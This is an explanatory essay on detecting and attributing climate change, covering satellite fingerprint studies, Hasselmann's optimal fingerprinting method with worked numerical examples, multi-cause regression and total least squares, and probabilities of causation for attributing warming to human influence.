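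After 20 years, a real trend would fail the test only 16% of the time, and a failure would lower the probability that the trend is real to 14%. After 30 years, a failure would lower it to below 0.1%. The forecast date tells researchers roughly when the lack of a detectable trend becomes meaningful evidence against one. Kulveit and colleagues want to watch the labour share, which has no such date.

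These percentages apply to a trend of a particular size, and a defender of the prediction can always reply that the trend is smaller or later than expected. For global warming, the usual reply was that the ocean was absorbing heat and delaying the warming. Hansen and colleagues calculated that the carbon dioxide added between 1880 and 1980 should have warmed the surface by 0.5 °C if the ocean stored no heat, by 0.4 °C if only its well-mixed top 100 metres did, and by 0.25 °C if heat also spread into the water below. In the worked example, halving the trend from 0.02 to 0.01 degrees a year would increase the time needed to reach the same ratio from 20 years to about 32.

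Skeptical Science's *Global warming hiatus claims prebunked in 1980s and 1990s* quotes a 1991 editorial by Watts and Morantine, who thought the signal might be "alive and well and hiding" in the middle depths of the ocean. The prediction of warming could still be tested, because inert chemical tracers had already shown, independently of the temperature record, roughly how quickly surface water mixes into the layers below. Hansen and colleagues found that a climate sensitivity much above 5.6 °C would fit the past century only if the ocean absorbed heat faster than scientists considered realistic, so the ocean could explain only a limited amount of missing warming. Cess and Goldenberg (1981) cite an estimate that the ocean would delay warming by a few years to a decade or so, and a signal still missing in, say, 2020 would have been far outside that range.

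### The satellite test

Satellites have measured the temperature of the atmosphere since late 1978 by recording the microwaves that oxygen molecules give off. *Celebrating the Anniversary of Three Key Events in Climate Change Science* (Santer, Bonfils and colleagues, 2019) uses 40 years of these data to examine when human-caused warming of the troposphere, the lowest layer of the atmosphere, emerged from the noise. Three groups process the satellite measurements separately: the University of Alabama in Huntsville (UAH), NOAA's Center for Satellite Applications and Research (STAR), and Remote Sensing Systems (RSS) in California.

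The test has four steps:

1. Average the simulated temperature changes from 37 climate models driven by human and natural influences, and extract the main geographical pattern of change. This is the fingerprint.
2. Compare each year's satellite map with the fingerprint and express the agreement as a single number. If the real atmosphere is changing as the models predict, the number should rise over the years.
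3. Do the same with the 7,200 years of control runs, where any agreement with the fingerprint is accidental.
4. Divide the observed trend in agreement by the standard deviation of trends of the same length in the control runs. The year of detection is the first year in which this ratio passes the chosen threshold and then stays above it.

| Dataset | Passed 3 sigma | Passed 5 sigma |
|---|---|---|
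| STAR | 1998 | 2003 |
| RSS | 1998 | 2005 |
| UAH | 2002 | 2016 |

The UAH result is the most persuasive because that dataset has consistently shown less warming than the others. Santer and colleagues also detected the signal without reweighting the pattern to suppress noise, a step that usually makes detection easier. Requiring the ratio to stay above the threshold helps avoid the nurse's mistake of announcing success in the first bad month. It also means that nobody could have declared the 1998 detection in 1998, because it depends on the next 20 years of data and on later corrections to the satellite records.

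Santer and colleagues put the probability that noise would produce such a match at about one in 741 at three sigma and one in 3.5 million at five sigma. The second figure needs some caution, because the control runs contain fewer than 270 separate 27-year trends, too few to show directly how often something so rare occurs. The figure assumes that the noise follows a bell curve far into its tail and that the models simulate the noise correctly. Santer and colleagues call the second assumption critical. They report that models slightly overstate the variability of tropospheric temperature on timescales of 5 to 20 years, which makes the test harder to pass. They cannot rule out that models understate it on timescales of 30 to 40 years, but the models would have to understate the noise by a factor of at least two to undo the three-sigma result, and that margin is better evidence than the one-in-3.5-million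 figure.

The US Department of Energy has since published a report disputing the fingerprint. *Modeled and Observed Stratospheric Temperature Changes* (Santer, Solomon and colleagues, 2026) rejects the report's claim and still identifies the fingerprint in satellite data with high confidence.

### Choosing where to look

How long a signal takes to appear depends on which quantity researchers measure. The National Research Council's *Carbon Dioxide and Climate* (1982) recommended averages over large areas. Greenhouse gases warm most of the troposphere, while natural variation warms some places and cools others, so averaging tends to cancel the natural part. Wigley and Barnett report that model studies found the highest signal-to-noise ratios in temperature and water vapour and the lowest in rainfall and air pressure at sea level. Rainfall matters greatly to farmers, but *Detecting the Climatic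 Effects of Increasing Carbon Dioxide*, a 1985 report for the US Department of Energy, predicted that long-term fluctuations would hide any change in it, even in averages over whole continents.

Measuring a suitable quantity can reveal a change early. Carbon dioxide warms the troposphere but cools the stratosphere, the layer from roughly 15 to 50 kilometres up. In a thought experiment in *Human influence on climate detectable in the late 19th century*, Santer, Solomon and colleagues (2025) supposed that scientists in 1860 had today's ability to measure temperatures throughout the atmosphere. Using nine climate models and a standard fingerprint method, they found that those scientists could have detected the cooling of the middle and upper stratosphere by about 1885, or by 1894 with measurements from the northern mid-latitudes alone.

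*A Thought Experiment Reveals the Fingerprints of Climate Change Came Early*, the researchers' article in Scientific American, explains that a rise in carbon dioxide of only 10 ppm between 1860 and 1899 was enough to cool the stratosphere noticeably, in a pattern quite different from the effects of the sun, the 1883 eruption of Krakatoa or internal variability. Warming of the troposphere emerges only in the second half of the twentieth century, partly because natural variation there looks more like the pattern of human-caused warming. The study assumes that the models simulate the nineteenth century correctly, since no stratospheric measurements from that time exist to check them.

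Guan, Santer and colleagues (2026) tried the same experiment with ozone in *The emergence of human influence on the ozone layer by the 1960s*. If modern satellites had been measuring ozone since 1950, they could have revealed human-caused loss in the tropical upper stratosphere by 1957, about 30 years before the discovery of the Antarctic ozone hole. The loss there was smaller than in the upper stratosphere nearer the poles, but natural variation was smaller by an even greater proportion. The total amount of ozone overhead, which policymakers have mostly watched, would not have revealed the loss at that stage, because its natural variation in the 1950s was at least twice the loss at every latitude.

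However, an early signal may be weak evidence of the harm people fear. The National Research Council recognised in 1982 that the stratosphere would cool strongly, with little natural variation to obscure the change. But the council wrote that, because the stratosphere's heat balance is largely independent of the air below, such cooling would confirm only that carbon dioxide had increased and that scientists understood roughly how it absorbs and emits radiation. A skeptic in 1885 could have accepted the result and still doubted that the surface would warm much. Early indicators are therefore most useful when a well-tested theory connects them to the harm.

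### The cost of waiting for certainty

A stricter threshold reduces false alarms but delays the detection of a real signal. In the worked example, the expected ratio reaches two sigma after about 15 years, three after 20 and five after 28. In the satellite data, raising the threshold from three sigma to five delayed detection by five years with STAR, seven with RSS and 14 with UAH. Scientific American reports that carbon dioxide has recently risen by about 54 ppm in 25 years. At that pace, it rises by about 30 ppm during a 14-year delay, three times as much as in the last four decades of the nineteenth century.

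As Santer and colleagues recount in their 2019 paper, a National Academy of Sciences panel led by the meteorologist Jule Charney warned in 1979 that heat uptake by the ocean would delay the signal, so humanity might get no warning "until the CO2 loading is such that an appreciable climate change is inevitable". By the time the signal is clear in surface temperature, gas already in the air will cause further warming because the ocean is still heating up.

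Physicists could wait for five-sigma evidence before announcing the Higgs boson because nothing got worse while they collected more data. With a growing risk, the threshold for acting should depend on how much harm each kind of mistake would do. If failing to act on a real danger would do ten times as much harm as taking a needless precaution, the precaution is worth taking once the probability of danger exceeds one in eleven, or about 9%. A scientist can therefore reasonably say, on the same evidence, that she has not detected a signal and that governments should prepare for one.

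Low thresholds cause more false alarms, especially when a group watches many indicators at once. At two sigma, noise alone will push a single indicator over the threshold about 2% of the time. With 20 independent indicators, the probability of at least one false alarm is 37%. A group that publicises every false alarm will soon lose its audience, so it needs either a stricter threshold for each indicator or a joint test of all of them, which Hasselmann's method provides.

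*Projected rapid response of stratospheric temperature to stringent climate mitigation* (2024) points out that internal variability and the ocean's slow response would also make the effect of sharp emissions cuts hard to see in surface temperature, and looks for an earlier sign in the stratosphere. A government that judged its climate policy by surface temperature alone might abandon it before the benefit became visible.

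## Optimal fingerprinting, step by step

A group that watches 20 indicators will see many false alarms. Climate datasets divide the globe into a grid, and an analyst who tested the temperature trend at each grid point separately would be watching far more than 20 indicators. Wigley (1990), in *Statistical comparison of spatial fields in model*, noted that map comparisons often involve hundreds or even thousands of grid points, while few model runs at the time were longer than 20 years. The German physicist Klaus Hasselmann, who later shared a Nobel Prize, had already proposed a way to test the whole map at once in his 1979 paper, *On the signal-to-noise problem in atmospheric response studies*.

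### Why testing each place separately fails

Suppose an analyst tests 2,000 grid points at the 5% level. Noise alone will push about 100 of them past the threshold. If the points were independent, the number would nearly always fall between 80 and 120, so 200 significant points would be overwhelming evidence of a real change.

But neighbouring points share the same weather. If one point shows a strong relationship by chance, its neighbours will tend to show it too, according to lecture slides from the International Centre for Theoretical Physics (ICTP) in Trieste. If the 2,000 points behave like only 20 separate regions, noise will push at least two regions, or a tenth of the map, past the threshold 26% of the time. The same 200 significant points are then weak evidence, and the analyst can't tell from the count alone how independent the points are.

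Testing each place separately can also miss a real change. Suppose all 20 regions have warmed by one standard deviation of their own noise. Only about three will pass a threshold of two standard deviations, even though the average over all 20 has a signal-to-noise ratio of √20, or about 4.5. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *Climate change science marks 40th anniversary of three key events* describes the move from local changes to global patterns as a key insight of Hasselmann's paper.

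To test a map as a whole, the analyst writes all its values as one long list, or vector. The list can also cover many years and several kinds of measurement. Thirty yearly maps of 2,000 points each make a list of 60,000 numbers, which we can picture as an arrow in a space of 60,000 dimensions. Natural variation also produces such arrows, and the analyst wants to know whether the observed arrow is unlike them.

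### Why the pattern has to come first

Noise adds to the observed arrow's length in every dimension, while the signal adds to it in only one direction, so checking whether the arrow is unusually long fails as a test for the signal.

For example, suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 1 in each dimension, independently, and the signal has a length of 4. An analyst who knows the signal's direction can ignore the other directions, and the signal is then four times the standard deviation of the noise. An analyst who doesn't know the direction has to test the total squared length. In 1,000 dimensions, noise alone gives a squared length of about 1,000, with a standard deviation of 45, and the signal adds only 16. The table shows how often each test would detect the signal if the analyst accepts a false alarm 5% of the time.

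| Dimensions the analyst has to search | Probability of detecting the signal |
|---|---|
| 1 (direction known) | 99% |
| 10 | 79% |
| 1,000 | 10% |

Hasselmann (1993), in *Optimal Fingerprints for the Detection of Time-dependent Climate Change*, compares searching for a signal without knowing its direction to looking for a "needle in a haystack". Climate scientists can usually avoid such a search because models predict the pattern. Bjorn Stevens, a director of the institute that Hasselmann once led, says similarly in the Max Planck Institute for Meteorology's *The Nobel Prize in Physics 2021* that physicists could find the tiny signal of gravitational waves from colliding black holes only because they had calculated its form beforehand.

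An analyst who took the pattern from the data she was testing would be searching all the dimensions after all. She does not need to know the pattern exactly, however. If models disagree, Hasselmann allows the signal to be any combination of a few patterns chosen in advance. As the table shows, searching ten dimensions costs some sensitivity but doesn't ruin the test. (The same extension lets researchers estimate the effects of several causes at once.)

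### Finding the best weights

Once the pattern is fixed, we can write the observations as

observations = c × g + noise

where g is the predicted pattern and c is its unknown strength, the scaling factor. The analyst reduces the long list of observations to a single number, the *detector*, by multiplying each observation by a weight and adding up the results:

d = f₁ × (first observation) + f₂ × (second observation) + …

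Hasselmann uses "fingerprint" for the list of weights, f. This is narrower than the ordinary meaning of a pattern that identifies a cause, because the best weights usually differ from the pattern.

To find the best weights, start with the simple case in which the noise in each variable is independent of the noise in the others. Let σ₁ be the standard deviation of the noise in the first variable, σ₂ in the second, and so on. If the signal has its predicted strength (c = 1), then

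signal in d = f₁g₁ + f₂g₂ + …

noise variance in d = f₁²σ₁² + f₂²σ₂² + …

We want weights that make the signal in d as large as possible relative to the standard deviation of the noise. Doubling every weight doubles both and leaves the ratio unchanged, so we can hold the signal fixed and look for the weights that give the least noise.

Now increase the first weight slightly and decrease the second just enough to keep the signal the same. If this reduces the noise, the original weights were not the best. At the best weights, no such trade can help, so each variable must add the same amount of noise variance per unit of extra signal. A small increase δ in f₁ adds δg₁ to the signal and about 2δf₁σ₁² to the noise variance. The quantity f₁σ₁²/g₁ must therefore be the same for every variable, which gives

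f₁ = g₁/σ₁², f₂ = g₂/σ₂², …

apart from a common factor that makes no difference. A variable deserves more weight if the predicted signal in it is large, and much less if it is noisy.

In the climate, the noise in different variables is correlated, so the analyst needs the *covariance matrix*, C. This is a table with the variance of each variable along its diagonal and, everywhere else, numbers that show how far two variables fluctuate together. The same argument then requires that C multiplied by f be proportional to g, so the best weights are

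f = C⁻¹g

where C⁻¹ is the inverse of C, the matrix equivalent of dividing by the noise. This is the result of Hasselmann's 1993 paper. The squared signal-to-noise ratio of the best detector is gᵀC⁻¹g (the pattern multiplied by its own best weights and added up). With independent noise, this is simply the sum of the squared ratios of the individual variables.

Other researchers reached the same answer in different ways. *Comparison of Statistically Optimal Approaches to Detecting Anthropogenic Climate Change* (Hegerl and North, 1997) showed that three of the methods are essentially the same. One looks for the best fingerprint, one for the best weighted average and one for the best filter. Engineers use similar techniques to pick radio and radar signals out of noise.

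### An example with two variables

Suppose that a model predicts a warming of 3 tenths of a degree on land around the Arctic and 2 tenths in the tropical ocean, so that g = (3, 2). The natural variation is independent in the two places, with a variance of 9 in the Arctic and 1 in the tropics, or standard deviations of 3 tenths and 1 tenth. (The numbers are invented, but high latitudes do tend to warm more and vary more.)

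| Test | Weights (Arctic, tropics) | Signal | Standard deviation of noise | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arctic alone | 1, 0 | 3 | 3 | 1.00 |
| Tropics alone | 0, 1 | 2 | 1 | 2.00 |
| Weights equal to the pattern | 3, 2 | 13 | 9.2 | 1.41 |
| Optimal weights | 1/3, 2 | 5 | 2.2 | 2.24 |

Weighting by the predicted pattern, which Hasselmann says many earlier studies in effect did, takes no account of the noise. It gives the Arctic the larger weight because the predicted warming there is larger. An analyst who starts with the tropics alone and then adds the Arctic in this way lowers her signal-to-noise ratio from 2.00 to 1.41, even though the Arctic contains real information about the signal. For a steady trend, she would need a record about a quarter longer to make up the loss. Equal weights are only slightly better, with a ratio of 1.58. Anyone who builds an index by adding up indicators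 faces the same problem, because including more of them can make a real change harder to see.

With optimal weights, adding the Arctic raises the ratio to 2.24. The gain over the tropics alone is small because the Arctic is noisy, but adding a variable never makes the test worse if the analyst knows the noise and weights the variable correctly.

Suppose the Arctic has warmed by 6 tenths of a degree and the tropics by 2 tenths. The optimal detector is then 1/3 × 6 + 2 × 2, or 6, which is 2.7 times the standard deviation of its noise. Noise alone would produce a value this high about 0.4% of the time. The analyst has run one test instead of two, so she doesn't have to correct for looking in more than one place. Without noise, the predicted signal would give a value of 5, so the scaling factor is 6/5, or 1.2. The Arctic alone would have given a scaling factor of 2, and the tropics alone 1. The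 combined estimate is closer to the tropical one because the tropics have twice the signal-to-noise ratio and so count four times as much.

### Weights that look wrong

If the noise in the two places is correlated, the best weight for the Arctic can be zero or negative, even though the model predicts that the Arctic will warm. The weight is zero at a correlation of 0.5, and −1 for every 6 on the tropics at a correlation of 0.8. At 0.8, the Arctic readings are useful mainly for measuring the noise that both places share, and subtracting some of them makes the tropical signal clearer. The ratio is again 2.24.

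The nurse could use her weekend trips in a similar way. The new estate hardly affects them, so they contain almost no signal, but roadworks slow both these and her early trips. Subtracting part of the weekend delay from the early delay removes some of the noise and keeps nearly all of the signal.

Correlation also changes how an analyst should weight different years. Fitting a straight line is the best test for a steady rise only if the noise in each year is independent. Hasselmann shows that when slow natural swings are large, the test should give more weight to the beginning and end of the record, and in extreme cases should use only the two ends. In one set of invented examples, his optimal weights raised the signal-to-noise ratio by 2% to 87%, with the largest gain when most of the noise came from slow swings.

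Because the optimal weights favour variables with little noise, it isn't obvious how much a successful test proves about the rest of the pattern. In the example, the tropics have six times the Arctic's weight. In 1979 Hasselmann took the cautious view that the data support only the part of the pattern that was tested. By 1993 he preferred to treat the predicted pattern as a single hypothesis, so that evidence for any part of it is evidence for the whole, but he granted that one could argue for either view. The cautious view is safer for anyone making decisions about the Arctic specifically. Hasselmann expected policymakers to want separate tests of regional predictions, which are less reliable than global ones.

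The test can be valid even if the predicted pattern is inaccurate. If the model had exaggerated the contrast by predicting 6 tenths for the Arctic and 1 tenth for the tropics, the resulting weights would still have detected the true signal with a ratio of 1.79. Hegerl and North point out that an error in the predicted shape makes a real signal easier to miss but doesn't produce false detections, and that an error in the predicted size doesn't affect detection. Both errors matter much more for attribution, because the analyst might reject the true cause when its predicted effect doesn't match the observations.

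### From the formula to real data

The formula has two inputs, g and C, and researchers know neither exactly. They take g from *forced runs*, model simulations in which greenhouse gases or other outside influences change as they have in reality. A simulated climate has its own El Niños, so a single run mixes the signal with noise. They can reduce the noise by averaging several runs that start from different conditions, or by extracting the dominant pattern of change from one run.

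Researchers usually estimate the noise covariance matrix C from control runs, but these runs provide too little data. For 2,000 grid points, C contains about two million different numbers, while a 1,000-year control run, which was long for the 1990s, contains only 33 separate 30-year periods. With so few samples, the estimated noise is exactly zero in almost all of the 2,000 dimensions, and the formula breaks down because it divides by the noise.

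Researchers therefore describe the map with a small number of patterns instead of thousands of points. They often choose the leading patterns of natural variation, such as the warming and cooling of the Pacific during El Niño and La Niña. They can construct these patterns so that their fluctuations are uncorrelated, and then the simple rule of dividing each part of the signal by its noise variance applies again. In an example based on a 1,000-year control run, Hegerl and North used ten patterns, which they considered enough to improve the weights without including small-scale patterns whose noise they could not estimate well. The chosen patterns must also be able to represent the predicted signal, or the analyst will discard it.

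Even in ten dimensions, some of the estimated variances will be too low by chance, and optimisation makes such errors worse because it gives more weight to whatever appears less noisy. In the two-variable example, if a short control run gives an estimate of 1 instead of 9 for the Arctic's noise variance, the supposedly optimal weights are (3, 2), the same as the naive ones. If the analyst uses the same control run to test the result, she will believe that her signal-to-noise ratio is 3.6 when it is really 1.41. Noise alone will pass her two-sigma threshold 22% of the time instead of 2%.

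To avoid this, researchers use one sample of noise to choose the weights and another to find out how large the detector can get by chance. If the first sample was misleading, the weights will be worse than they could be, but the second sample will show how noisy the detector really is. Hegerl and North note that such a test errs on the side of caution. However, separate samples don't help if every model understates the slow natural swings. (Researchers later disagreed about how reliable such estimates of C are.)

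### The first test on the observed warming

Researchers were slow to use the method. *From Decoding Turbulence to Unveiling the Fingerprint of Climate Change* (von Storch, 2022), a book about Hasselmann by a former colleague, calls the 1979 paper a challenge for readers and the 1993 version extremely clear. Others had already applied the method to sea surface temperatures and to simulated ocean data when *Detecting greenhouse-gas-induced climate change with an optimal fingerprint method* (Hegerl, von Storch, Hasselmann and colleagues, 1996) used it to look for greenhouse warming in the observed record.

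They calculated trends in near-surface temperature over periods of 15 to 30 years at each point on a global grid. They took the predicted pattern from a simulation of rising greenhouse gases in a model of the ocean and atmosphere. They estimated the noise from long control runs of several models and from the observations themselves, after subtracting an estimate of the greenhouse warming. Unlike the control runs, the observations also include the effects of volcanoes and the sun.

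Hegerl and colleagues rejected the hypothesis that the 20-year and 30-year warming trends ending in 1994 were natural, with a stated risk of error below 2.5%. The risk rose to 5% when they used one control run, which was dominated by a single extreme event that they considered questionable. They also described these figures as the probability that the warming was due to natural variability, which is the mistake Shepherd warns about.

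Optimising the weights raised the signal-to-noise ratio by 10 to 30% in most cases. For a steady trend, that is equivalent to adding roughly two to six years to a 30-year record, so it could bring detection forward by a few years but could not reveal a signal that was far too weak. The geography of the warming did not help much either, because the predicted pattern was mostly warming everywhere. Once Hegerl and colleagues removed the global average, the match between prediction and observations was positive "but not very high".

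A follow-up study added the cooling effect of sulphate pollution to the pattern. Hegerl and North report that it found signal-to-noise ratios between 2.8 and 4.9 for recent 30-year trends, depending on which data it used to estimate the noise. With some of those noise estimates, optimisation lowered the ratio. Optimisation was not really feasible for winter and spring because the structure of natural variation was so uncertain.

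The IPCC's *Optimal Fingerprint Methods*, part of its 2001 assessment, describes several studies that used the optimisation step, so von Storch's claim that researchers hardly ever used it seems exaggerated. Every new study it covers that looked for a single pattern in global temperature found a human influence, both at the surface and higher in the atmosphere. Results for smaller regions and for other quantities were less clear, and one study found no significant change in average annual rainfall.

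The follow-up study also tested the 30-year warming trend that ended in the 1940s. According to the IPCC, that trend was larger than internal variability would be expected to produce, though less clearly than recent trends were. Greenhouse gases had risen much less by then, so some other outside influence may have contributed, or the estimate of internal variability may have been too low.

Hegerl and colleagues stressed this second possibility. They called their estimate of natural variability the best they could offer, but said it had large uncertainties. A modest error would have mattered, because a result exactly at the 2.5% level has a 5% probability of occurring by chance if the true noise is 20% larger than the estimate.

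They concluded that they had detected significant warming caused by something outside the climate system. They did not claim to have shown that greenhouse gases alone had caused it, because that would require knowing how the climate responds to the sun, volcanoes and sulphate pollution, and how those responses combine.

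## Separating human causes from natural ones

Greenhouse gases warm the surface, but so would a brighter sun or a few decades without large volcanic eruptions. Hegerl and colleagues could not distinguish these causes with the pattern they used in 1996, because a brighter sun would also warm the surface almost everywhere. To identify the cause, researchers need to find a place, time or quantity for which the predicted effects differ.

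### Warming below and cooling above

Carbon dioxide and the sun affect the upper atmosphere differently. In 1967 Syukuro Manabe and Richard Wetherald calculated the effect of carbon dioxide with a model that represented the whole atmosphere as a single column of air. Carbon Brief's *How a 1967 study greatly influenced climate change science* recounts that in 1963 Fritz Möller had found the results of such calculations so sensitive to a model's assumptions that he thought the whole theory had become "very questionable". In Manabe and Wetherald's model, according to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Carbon dioxide heats the atmosphere* (2021), doubling carbon dioxide from 300 to 600 ppm warmed the surface by 2.36 °C, and halving it cooled the surface by 2.28 °C. The upper atmosphere, however, cooled as carbon dioxide increased.

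The stratosphere gets much of its heat from sunlight and loses heat when carbon dioxide and other gases radiate it to space. Extra carbon dioxide increases the loss but not the supply, so the stratosphere cools until the two balance again. A brighter sun would increase the supply, warming both the stratosphere and the air below. UGA Extension's *How a 1967 study greatly influenced climate change science* (2015) notes that observations have since shown significant stratospheric cooling.

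Stratospheric cooling is strong evidence against the sun as the main cause of the warming, but it does not isolate the effect of carbon dioxide. The course notes *Radiative-Convective Models* explain that the stratosphere is warm because ozone there absorbs sunlight. Destroying ozone therefore cools the stratosphere too, and industrial chemicals destroyed a good deal of ozone in the twentieth century. An analyst who attributed all of the cooling to carbon dioxide would overstate its effect. Timing helps somewhat, because in the thought experiment by Santer and colleagues, scientists could have detected the cooling by about 1885, long before those chemicals existed. For recent decades, however, researchers have to estimate both effects at once.

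### One equation for several causes

To do this, they extend the single-pattern equation from Hasselmann's method into a regression with several signals:

observations = β₁ × (first signal) + β₂ × (second signal) + … + noise

Each β is the scaling factor for one cause, and the analyst weights the observations as in optimal fingerprinting. According to the IPCC's *Methods Used to Detect Externally Forced Signals* (2007), a study that attributes a change to people needs at least one human signal and a separate natural one. If the analyst splits these signals further, for example into greenhouse gases and sulphate pollution, they don't have to rely on the models for the relative strength of each.

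Here is an invented example with two causes and two observations, in °C:

| | Lower atmosphere | Stratosphere |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted effect of greenhouse gases | +0.6 | −0.9 |
| Predicted effect of a brighter sun | +0.2 | +0.2 |
| Observed change | +0.7 | −0.8 |
| Standard deviation of noise | 0.1 | 0.2 |

The lower atmosphere alone cannot separate the two causes. A greenhouse factor of 1.17 with no change in the sun fits it exactly, and so does a solar factor of 3.5 with no greenhouse effect. But a solar effect 3.5 times as strong as predicted would have warmed the stratosphere by 0.7 °C, and in fact it cooled by 0.8 °C. The difference is more than seven times the standard deviation of the noise. Only a greenhouse factor of 1.0 and a solar factor of 0.5 match both observations:

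0.6 × 1.0 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.7

−0.9 × 1.0 + 0.2 × 0.5 = −0.8

If the noise in the two layers is independent, the standard error is 0.15 for the greenhouse factor and 0.5 for the solar one. The 95% intervals extend about two standard errors either way, so they run from 0.7 to 1.3 for greenhouse gases and from −0.5 to 1.5 for the sun. The analyst then checks whether each interval contains 0 (no effect) and whether it contains 1 (the predicted effect).

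| Interval | Example | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Excludes 0, includes 1 | 0.7 to 1.3 | The effect is detectable and agrees with the predicted size |
| Excludes both | 0.3 to 0.7 | The effect is detectable but differs from the predicted size |
| Includes both | −0.5 to 1.5 | The data cannot distinguish the predicted effect from none |
| Includes 0, excludes 1 | −0.4 to 0.6 | There is no detectable effect, and the predicted size does not fit |

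In this example, the sun could have changed the temperature of the lower atmosphere by anything from −0.1 to +0.3 °C. That range includes zero, but it doesn't show that the sun had no effect. Greenhouse gases warmed the lower atmosphere by 0.4 to 0.8 °C.

These intervals assume that the list of causes is complete. The analyst's first fit matched the observations perfectly, but it would be wrong if she had left out a cause. Suppose she forgot ozone loss, which had cooled the stratosphere by 0.5 °C and left the lower atmosphere unchanged. Once she includes it, the greenhouse factor falls from 1.0 to 0.67 and the solar factor rises from 0.5 to 1.5.

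Including a rival cause doesn't help much if its pattern is too similar to the greenhouse pattern. Suppose we replaced the sun in the example with a cause that warmed the lower atmosphere by 0.2 °C and cooled the stratosphere by 0.2 °C. The standard error of the greenhouse factor would rise from 0.15 to 0.75, and its interval would run from about −1.2 to 1.8. The analyst could no longer detect a greenhouse effect, even though the observations would be just as accurate.

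Allen and Tett (1999), in *Checking for model consistency in optimal fingerprinting*, used weather balloon measurements to detect the influence of greenhouse gases on the vertical temperature pattern with high confidence. The combined effect of sulphate pollution and ozone loss was less clear.

### Checking what the fit leaves over

The intervals are reliable only if the estimate of the noise is reliable. Allen and Tett warned that any climate model is likely to show too little variation on small spatial scales, and optimisation makes this error worse.

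Their check uses the *residuals*, the part of the observations that remains after the analyst subtracts the scaled signals. If the fit is good and the noise estimate is right, the residuals should vary about as much as the control runs do. In the two-number example there is nothing to check, because two scaling factors can match two observations exactly. With ten independent observations, the analyst would divide each residual by the standard deviation of its noise in the control runs, square the results and add them up. The total should be about 8, because fitting two factors uses up two of the ten observations. A total of 20 or more would occur only about 1% of the time if nothing were wrong. It would suggest that the real climate varies more than the model, that a predicted signal has the wrong shape, or that a cause is missing. (Real studies use a version of this test that also allows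 for the limited length of the control runs.)

If the residuals are too large, Allen and Tett recommend restricting the analysis to features for which the model's variability is adequate or, "more accurately, cannot be shown to be deficient". The qualification is important, because a small test will miss many errors. In the ten-observation example, if the standard deviation of the real noise were 20% larger than the model's, the residuals would fail a test at the 5% level only about 22% of the time. (Critics later attacked the statistical basis of the test as well.)

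### When the predicted signal is noisy too

Averaging several model runs reduces the noise in the predicted signals but does not eliminate it. Early studies avoided the problem by taking the greenhouse pattern from simulations of the mid-twenty-first century, when the warming is so large that the noise hardly matters. But simulations of the future cannot show how the effects of the sun and volcanoes developed over the past century, so later studies compared simulations of the twentieth century with observations of the same years, often averaging only four runs for each signal.

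Ordinary regression treats the predicted signal as exact. But the signal contains noise that doesn't match the observations, and the fit reduces the mismatch by shrinking the whole signal. This biases the scaling factor towards zero. If the noise in a single run varies as much as the signal does, a perfect model will get a scaling factor of about 0.5 instead of 1. Averaging four runs raises it to about 0.8. An analyst who did not know this would conclude that the model exaggerates the response.

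*Estimating signal amplitudes in optimal fingerprinting, part I* (Allen and Stott, 2003) used total least squares to remove the bias. This method assumes that both the observations and the predicted signals contain errors. It finds the scaling factors that require the smallest total correction to both, measured relative to the noise in each.

Their simplest example has a single trend, which is 2 units in the observations and 1 unit in the average of four model runs. Noise gives the observed trend, and the trend in each model run, a standard deviation of 1 unit. The best estimate is that the real response is twice the modelled one. If the modelled trend were exact, the probability that the real response is more than 4.5 times the modelled one would be below 1%. But the average of four runs still has a standard deviation of half a unit, so the model's underlying trend could be much smaller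 than 1. Allowing for this raises the probability to about 13%. Ordinary regression, which treats the modelled trend as exact, can therefore hide the possibility that a model badly understates the response. People planning for climate change would probably want to know about this error most.

Allen and Stott stress that total least squares is no substitute for running the model more often. They write that three or four runs may be enough for greenhouse gases, but a weak signal like the sun's probably needs more. The economist and critic McKitrick (2022) quotes a reply in which Allen says newer methods have largely replaced his and Stott's.

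### Simulating a world without the cause

Researchers isolate the effect of one cause by switching forcings on and off in a climate model. They can run the model with that cause alone, or run it with every cause except that one and compare the result with a run that includes them all.

These two approaches agree only if the combined effect equals the sum of the separate effects. Suppose the new housing estate alone would add 3 minutes to the nurse's drive and the traffic lights alone would add 1, but together they add 6 because the longer queue no longer clears in one green phase. In a simulation with only the estate, its effect is 3 minutes. In a simulation with everything except the estate, the delay falls from 6 minutes to 1, so the estate's effect is 5 minutes. The second figure is the right one if she wants to know how much shorter her drive would be if nobody had built the estate.

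Hannart and Naveau (2018), in *Probabilities of Causation of Climate Changes*, therefore argue that attribution needs simulations that include everything except the suspected cause. For human influence as a whole, simulations with only the sun and volcanoes already meet this need. But the main international collection at the time had no simulations with everything except carbon dioxide, so researchers had to approximate them by subtracting the effect of carbon dioxide alone. This works well for temperature over large areas, where the combined effect is close to the sum of the separate effects. It is less reliable for rainfall and for parts of the southern hemisphere, where the causes appear to interact.

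### Was the cause necessary, sufficient or both?

A scaling factor measures the strength of an effect, but it isn't a probability that one thing caused another. Hannart and Naveau define that probability with the causal theory of the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Let p₁ be the probability of an event in the world with the suspected cause, and p₀ its probability in the simulated world without it. If the cause comes from outside the system and never makes the event less likely, then

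probability that the cause was necessary = 1 − p₀/p₁

probability that it was sufficient = 1 − (1 − p₁)/(1 − p₀)

probability that it was both = p₁ − p₀

A cause is *necessary* if the event would not have happened without it, and *sufficient* if adding the cause to a world without it would produce the event. Hannart and Naveau suggest that a judge assigning blame should care more about necessity, while a government deciding how to prevent future events should care more about sufficiency. The IPCC's two conditions for attribution implicitly require both. The observed change must agree with the expected response, which corresponds to sufficiency, and disagree with the rival explanations, which corresponds to necessity.

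The answer depends on how researchers define the event. The probabilities in this table are invented, but they follow the argument that Hannart and Naveau make about global warming:

| Definition of "global warming" | p₁ | p₀ | Necessary | Sufficient | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any warming trend at all | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| A trend at least as large as observed | 0.50 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
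| A trend above some value in between | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.96 |

Natural variation often produces some warming, so human influence is not necessary for that. A trend as large as the observed one almost never occurs without human influence, but it occurs only about half the time with it, so human influence is often not sufficient. Hannart and Naveau choose a threshold between the two, one the real climate passed, that maximizes the probability that human influence is both necessary and sufficient for passing it. They choose the weights for different regions and decades in a similar way.

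They applied this method to surface temperature in six regions over the nine decades from 1910 to 2000, using simulations from a single French climate model. The probability that human influence was both necessary and sufficient for the observed change was 0.9999. The global average alone gave 0.978, while the differences between regions and decades gave 0.9994, so most of the evidence came from those differences. For global rainfall from 1979 to 2012, the probability was only 0.43.

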